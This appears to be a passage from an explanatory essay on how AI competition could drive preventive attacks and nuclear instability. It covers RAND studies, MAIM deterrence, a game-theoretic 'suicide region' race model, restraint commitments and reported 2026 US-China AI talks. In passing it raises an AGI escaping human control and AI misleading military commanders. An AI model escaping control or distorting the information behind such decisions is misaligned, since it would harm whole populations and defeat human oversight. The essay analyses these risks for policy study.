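The danger is greatest in a crisis. Suppose the stronger state thinks its rival might fire all 100 of its missiles, and leave aside missile defence and every other reason not to attack. If a first strike would leave the rival with 55 missiles, it reduces the damage the stronger state can expect only if that state thinks the chance of the rival firing is above 55%. If the strike would leave 11, the threshold falls to 11%. The rival can make the same calculation and may become more afraid of being attacked. Firing first would not save it, because it could not destroy the stronger state's arsenal, but its leaders might still fire if they were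 convinced that they were about to lose their weapons. Fearon considers this kind of mutual fear a more likely cause of nuclear war than a planned first strike.

AI could reduce this danger if it made warnings more reliable, which NTI (2025), an American nuclear security organisation, lists among the technology's opportunities. But two Chinese military institutes warned in 2026 that AI could amplify false information and mislead commanders. In 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Philip Reiner, who runs the Institute for Security and Technology, told The New York Times that nobody was handing that decision to AI, but that AI would now shape all the information behind it. A leader with 90 seconds to decide would have almost no chance to check that information.

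## Would a state use force to stop a rival's lead in AI?

A state that fears a rival's AI could attack the project instead of waiting for the lead to grow. AI development depends on large data centres at fixed locations. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States, but that war had started for other reasons, as had many of the wars in which states attacked nuclear programmes. No state is publicly known to have attacked a rival solely to stop its AI from improving, so any estimate of the danger has to rely on theory, comparisons with other weapons and a few simulated crises.

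### When would an attack look worthwhile?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) sets out what would make a preventive attack over artificial general intelligence (AGI) more or less likely. The AI newsletter *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes the four main variables from the version RAND published: the expected change in the balance of power, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose, and whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes excessive demands by a rival that has grown stronger, so a state could fear a rival's AI lead without expecting an invasion.

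The earlier formula for attacks on nuclear programmes needs only small changes to include all four variables. An attack is worthwhile if

q × h × n × B > C

- q is the chance that the attack works
- h is the chance that the rival would exploit its lead
- n is the number of years of exploitation that a successful attack would prevent
- B is what the state would lose in each of those years
- C is the cost of attacking

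Suppose B is 40, the cost C is 60, and q and h are both 0.5. If the rival's lead would last ten years, attacking to prevent it is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 × 40 = 100, more than the cost. If the state expects to catch up after two years, attacking is worth only 20, so it does not attack.

The speed of the change matters as well as its size and duration. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a lagging state has time to copy its rival or strengthen its defences. The RAND study finds that the pressure to attack is highest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from developing it first.

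Clark sees a dilemma in telling leaders how powerful AI could become, because it would help them prepare but could also make them more willing to attack.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND games in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, even though the government would have had to bypass its usual procedures. However, the participants lost nothing if their advice was bad, so the games are better evidence of how advisers might argue than of what a president would do. An aggressive response also need not mean a military attack.

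### Would the leader or the laggard attack?

After examining three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash judged that the probability of war was low. They found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

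One possible reason the leading state would be more likely to attack is that it would know more about AGI's military value. If a lagging state thinks there is only a 30% chance that its rival's project will produce an AGI with much military value, the expected benefit of attacking in the ten-year example falls from 100 to 30, which is less than the 60 it would lose by attacking. A state that already had AGI would know what AGI could do, so it would have less reason to discount the danger of a rival getting it too. Its own AI might also reduce its losses from an attack or make the attack more likely to succeed.

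But the same AI should help the leader defend itself, so the leader would have less to fear from a rival that was catching up. The United States also let its nuclear monopoly end without attacking the Soviet Union, although American leaders expected this to make their country less safe. This is only one case, but it fits the RAND study's low estimate of the overall danger.

### Deterring a race by threatening to disable it

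In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of such attacks could discourage a race. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) explain in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that, under MAIM, a state that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. The sabotage might begin with cyberattacks and extend to strikes on data centres or their power supplies.

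In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney notes that MAIM's supporters both predict that states will behave this way and recommend it as the safest realistic route to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important area. Delaney tests the prediction by asking whether China would stop the United States from developing superintelligence on its own. He divides the prediction into three claims and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier claims are true.

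| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

The chance that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. The same figures imply a 42% chance that China carries out attacks that cause such a delay, and a 17% chance that it does so but the United States refuses to back down. These estimates sound much more alarming than the RAND study's conclusion, but Delaney counts cyberattacks that might never lead to fighting. Lowering each of his three guesses by ten percentage points would also reduce the 25% to 15%.

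A person could accept the prediction but reject the recommendation. MAIM could lead to a negotiated slowdown that gave researchers more time to make AI safe, but it could also start a nuclear war. Delaney thinks the choice depends on how bad one thinks that war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without a delay, and how much one values a future in which China shares power.

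### Would a rival know when to act?

For MAIM to work, a state has to notice its rival's progress, but a data centre's software is hard to see from outside. Delaney expects Chinese spies to learn much about American projects, and thinks China would have time to respond if AI progress accelerated over months or years. But influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so China could underestimate the importance of even accurate intelligence.

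The state must also decide when the project has become dangerous enough to attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats an objection he made with his RAND colleagues. He doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for an attack.

Without a threshold, the leading state can advance in steps that each seem too small to fight over. Suppose China would attack if the United States suddenly increased the computing power of its largest AI project by 50%, but would tolerate an increase of 10%. Five increases of 10% would raise the total by 61% without triggering an attack. A rule against using AI to automate AI research has the same problem, because automation is gradual.

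Delaney's list of counter-arguments draws partly on Hendrycks and Khoja's reply to their critics. One is that a vague threshold can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never fire. China could also begin with minor sabotage, which would show the United States where the limit was and leave time to negotiate before anything worse happened.

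The comparison with aircraft is only partly convincing because a NATO government can track an aircraft in its airspace, while China would have to infer the danger from incomplete intelligence about a secret project. Minor sabotage is a clear warning only if the United States knows who did it, but knowing that also gives the United States a reason to retaliate.

### Could an attack work without starting a war?

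Mazarr argues that the threat behind MAIM isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney lists the reply that computing power is currently concentrated in relatively few places and fairly easy to disrupt.

They disagree partly because they have different amounts of damage in mind. Crippling a country's whole AI industry might well require hundreds of successful attacks. Causing a six-month delay would probably require fewer, and at the present pace it would cancel nearly all of the estimated American lead. But the United States would resume its progress afterwards, so China might have to keep attacking. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China developed its own AI in the meantime. He expects that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would also accept limits on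 its own projects in return for an American slowdown.

Mazarr's objection applies most strongly to threats of open attack. Rivals already carry out cyberattacks on each other, so a threat of more is easy to believe, but the damage may be too small to stop a determined government. Missile strikes could do more damage, but they would hit the territory of a nuclear power. The United States might also treat an attack on its data centres as an attack on its economy and armed forces, since both depend on them.

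The two approaches also lead to opposite advice about data centres. The RAND study recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant sites, so that AGI development does not depend on a few vulnerable ones. In the ten-year example, cutting the chance of a successful attack from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces the value of attacking from 100 to 40, so the state no longer attacks. MAIM, however, works only if the sites remain vulnerable. Delaney notes that MAIM's supporters might want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and might oppose the highest level of cybersecurity because it would hide progress from rivals and make cyberattacks less effective.

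Few governments would willingly leave such a valuable technology exposed to attack, especially as weak security would also make it easier to steal. But if protecting the sites takes years, a rival may conclude that its last chance to attack is disappearing.

### Why might a nuclear-armed state take the risk?

A nuclear state that lags in AI can safely wait if either of two views described by Rendall and colleagues is right. Some analysts think espionage would soon remove any lead, and Fearon thinks countermeasures would protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. But Rendall and colleagues also warn that very rapid progress in AI could give one state a decisive advantage, and that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a state quick to use force in a crisis.

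A weaker nuclear state might also respond by automating its launch decisions. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Automation could help a state retaliate after losing its leaders, but it would also give software more influence over whether a nuclear war starts.

Nuclear weapons affect both sides of the formula. If the lagging state can retaliate, its rival is less likely to exploit a lead, which lowers h. If the leading state can retaliate too, attacking its AI project could bring enormous losses, which raises C. Suppose h is 0.1 instead of 0.5 and C is 500 instead of 60. Preventing the ten-year lead is then worth 20, far less than C. This restraint weakens if the lagging state believes that AI will soon let its rival destroy its nuclear forces.

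### The "suicide region"

A state could also try to win the race instead of stopping its rival. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that two rational states might both race to deploy AGI even if each expected to be worse off as a result.

In the model, the first state to deploy AGI pays a cost I. The AGI is safe with probability π, in which case it produces benefits worth V. The second state gets a share S of those benefits and the first gets the rest. If the AGI is not safe, it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. More safety research makes π higher but delays deployment. On average, deploying first is worth

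(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and coming second is worth

SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both expressions. It therefore has no effect on which position is better, however large D is. As long as S is less than one-half, going first is better if

V > I / [(1 − 2S)π]

But deploying AGI has a positive expected value only if

V > [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. If I is 10, π is 0.5, S is zero and D is 100, the region runs from 20 to 120. If V is 60, going first is worth 30 − 50 − 10 = −30 and coming second is worth −50, so each state wants to go first. If D rises to 1,000, the payoffs fall to −480 and −500, but going first is still better by 20. The region's upper limit rises to 1,020.

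A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an even stronger reason to race. If it thinks its own AGI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%, and D, the harm from a catastrophe, is 100, this difference adds 10 to the advantage of going first. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the state would rather deploy than let its rival do so, even if a safe AGI were worth almost nothing. The added advantage grows with D, so greater fear of catastrophe makes this state more eager to race.

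The result depends on what a state expects to happen if it waits. Tan describes a different model, from RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, in which both states can hold back if the expected harm from unsafe AGI is greater than the advantage of being first. He replies that RAND's model covers the choice before a race begins, while his own covers a race already under way. The first numerical example fits both accounts. Going first gives a state −30, while waiting gives it −50 if its rival deploys anyway and zero if its rival also waits. The state therefore goes first if it thinks its rival will deploy, and waits if it trusts its rival to wait.

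### What changes if the loser can retaliate?

Tan contrasts the AGI race, which a worse AI catastrophe does not deter, with a nuclear standoff, in which a more destructive war does deter a first strike. A state that does not strike first can expect to stay at peace, which is worth about zero in the model. A first strike is therefore worthwhile only if the value of victory exceeds [I + (1 − π)D] / π, where π is now the chance of destroying the rival's weapons before they can be used. With the same numbers, this threshold is 120 when D is 100 and 1,020 when D is 1,000.

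This contrast depends on AGI letting the winner dominate the loser completely, leaving it with no credible second strike. If Fearon is right that nuclear forces would survive, the loser could threaten retaliation to protect its independence and demand a share of the benefits. If this raises S from zero to 0.4, with V at 60 and D at 100, going first is worth −42 and coming second is worth −38, so neither state wants to go first.

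An article for the Lowy Institute bases a policy argument on the same reasoning and concludes that mutual destruction would no longer deter the two sides. That conclusion is too strong if the loser keeps its nuclear weapons. Tan's point about accidents still holds, however, because an AGI that escaped control could harm both countries, whoever built it, and nuclear retaliation would not prevent that.

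The model also leaves out preventive attack. Suppose a state in the first example could reliably stop its rival's project and end the race, with a payoff of −20. It would prefer this to going first (−30) or coming second (−50). In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a related argument against an American race to superintelligence. People who favour such a race assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. If both assumptions are true, China also has a strong reason to use force before the United States succeeds.

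### Would anyone believe the winner's promise?

The United States could try to reduce this danger by promising not to use its AI to threaten other countries' survival. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how to make such a promise credible. They doubt that AI would necessarily give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, but a rival might attack because it feared that AI would.

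The commitment problem is especially severe because a US promise not to exploit its AI lead would have to hold after a huge change in power. Suppose the United States would lose 100 units of value from damaged trust if it broke the promise, but would gain 50 by exploiting its lead today and 500 by doing so once it had a decisive strategic advantage. It would have a good reason to keep the promise today, but not once it had that advantage. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival if the United States benefited.

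The government's intentions could change too. If each new president had an independent 90% chance of wanting to keep the promise, there would be only a 59% chance that five in a row would want to. Patell and Guest add that having so much power might make leaders more aggressive.

They therefore also consider ways to make the promise difficult or impossible to break. One is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI model's behaviour. Delaney suggests that the model might also have to block any attempt to build another AI without this safeguard. But China would need some way to check that the American military was using that model and had not secretly trained another.

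Patell and Guest think that if a rival is certain that only the United States will get powerful AI, it would be difficult for the United States to make the rival a credible promise, and doing so might require technical breakthroughs. Their argument is stronger if the rival is unsure. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, a 40% chance that the United States would then obtain that advantage, and a 50% chance that the United States would use it to destroy the Chinese state. The overall risk of destruction is 10%. If American assurances halve the last probability, the overall risk falls to 5%.

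Suppose the destruction of the Chinese state would be a loss of 1,000, and that an attack would bring a loss of 40 but have a 50% chance of preventing that destruction. If the risk of destruction is 10%, attacking reduces the expected loss by 50, which is more than 40, so China attacks. If the risk is 5%, attacking reduces it by only 25, so China holds back. Incomplete trust in the rival could therefore be enough to prevent an attack, and it might need to last only until China caught up.

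Hendrycks and Khoja think states cannot trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that this ignores what a state could do to earn trust. Delaney adds that the United States might hold back even if it were sure of winning, because trying to overthrow the Chinese government would put American cities at risk if some Chinese nuclear weapons survived. That risk would make an American promise not to attack easier to believe, but China would also need the promise less.

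### Preparing to live with a rival's AI

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes an approach that relies less on trust. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however AI develops, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

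A country that could withstand its rival's AI would lose less by falling behind (a smaller B in the formula), so it would have less reason to attack. This makes Rideout attractive even to people who disagree about how soon AGI will arrive. But preparing for weapons that nobody has invented yet may be difficult, and some defences, such as missile defences, could frighten a rival.

### What did Washington and Beijing agree in 2026?

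When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would also meet by November. The talks aren't necessarily limited to superintelligence, because the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term instead of "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026).

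On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (HeadTopics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

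Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Xi and Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the two sides could disagree about what counts as major, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether an officer had considered an AI system's advice before approving it. The detailed wording is Bessent's, while in the account by China's state news agency, Xi spoke more generally about keeping AI under human control.

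BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on AI safety, but it is unclear what the guardrails would require. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump still opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety. Neither government appears to have announced a limit on the pace of AI development or promised not to attack the other's data centres.

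The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American data centre failed during a crisis, officials could ask China about it before deciding it was sabotage. China might lie, but the call would at least give both sides more time to check.

The dispute over chips could instead give China more reason to attack. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November and that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The restrictions may help the United States stay ahead for longer, but if China expects a longer period of weakness, n rises and so does the value of a preventive attack.

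At their summit, Trump told Xi that their countries were "never going to have a problem" as long as the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and an American lead in AI could outlast it.
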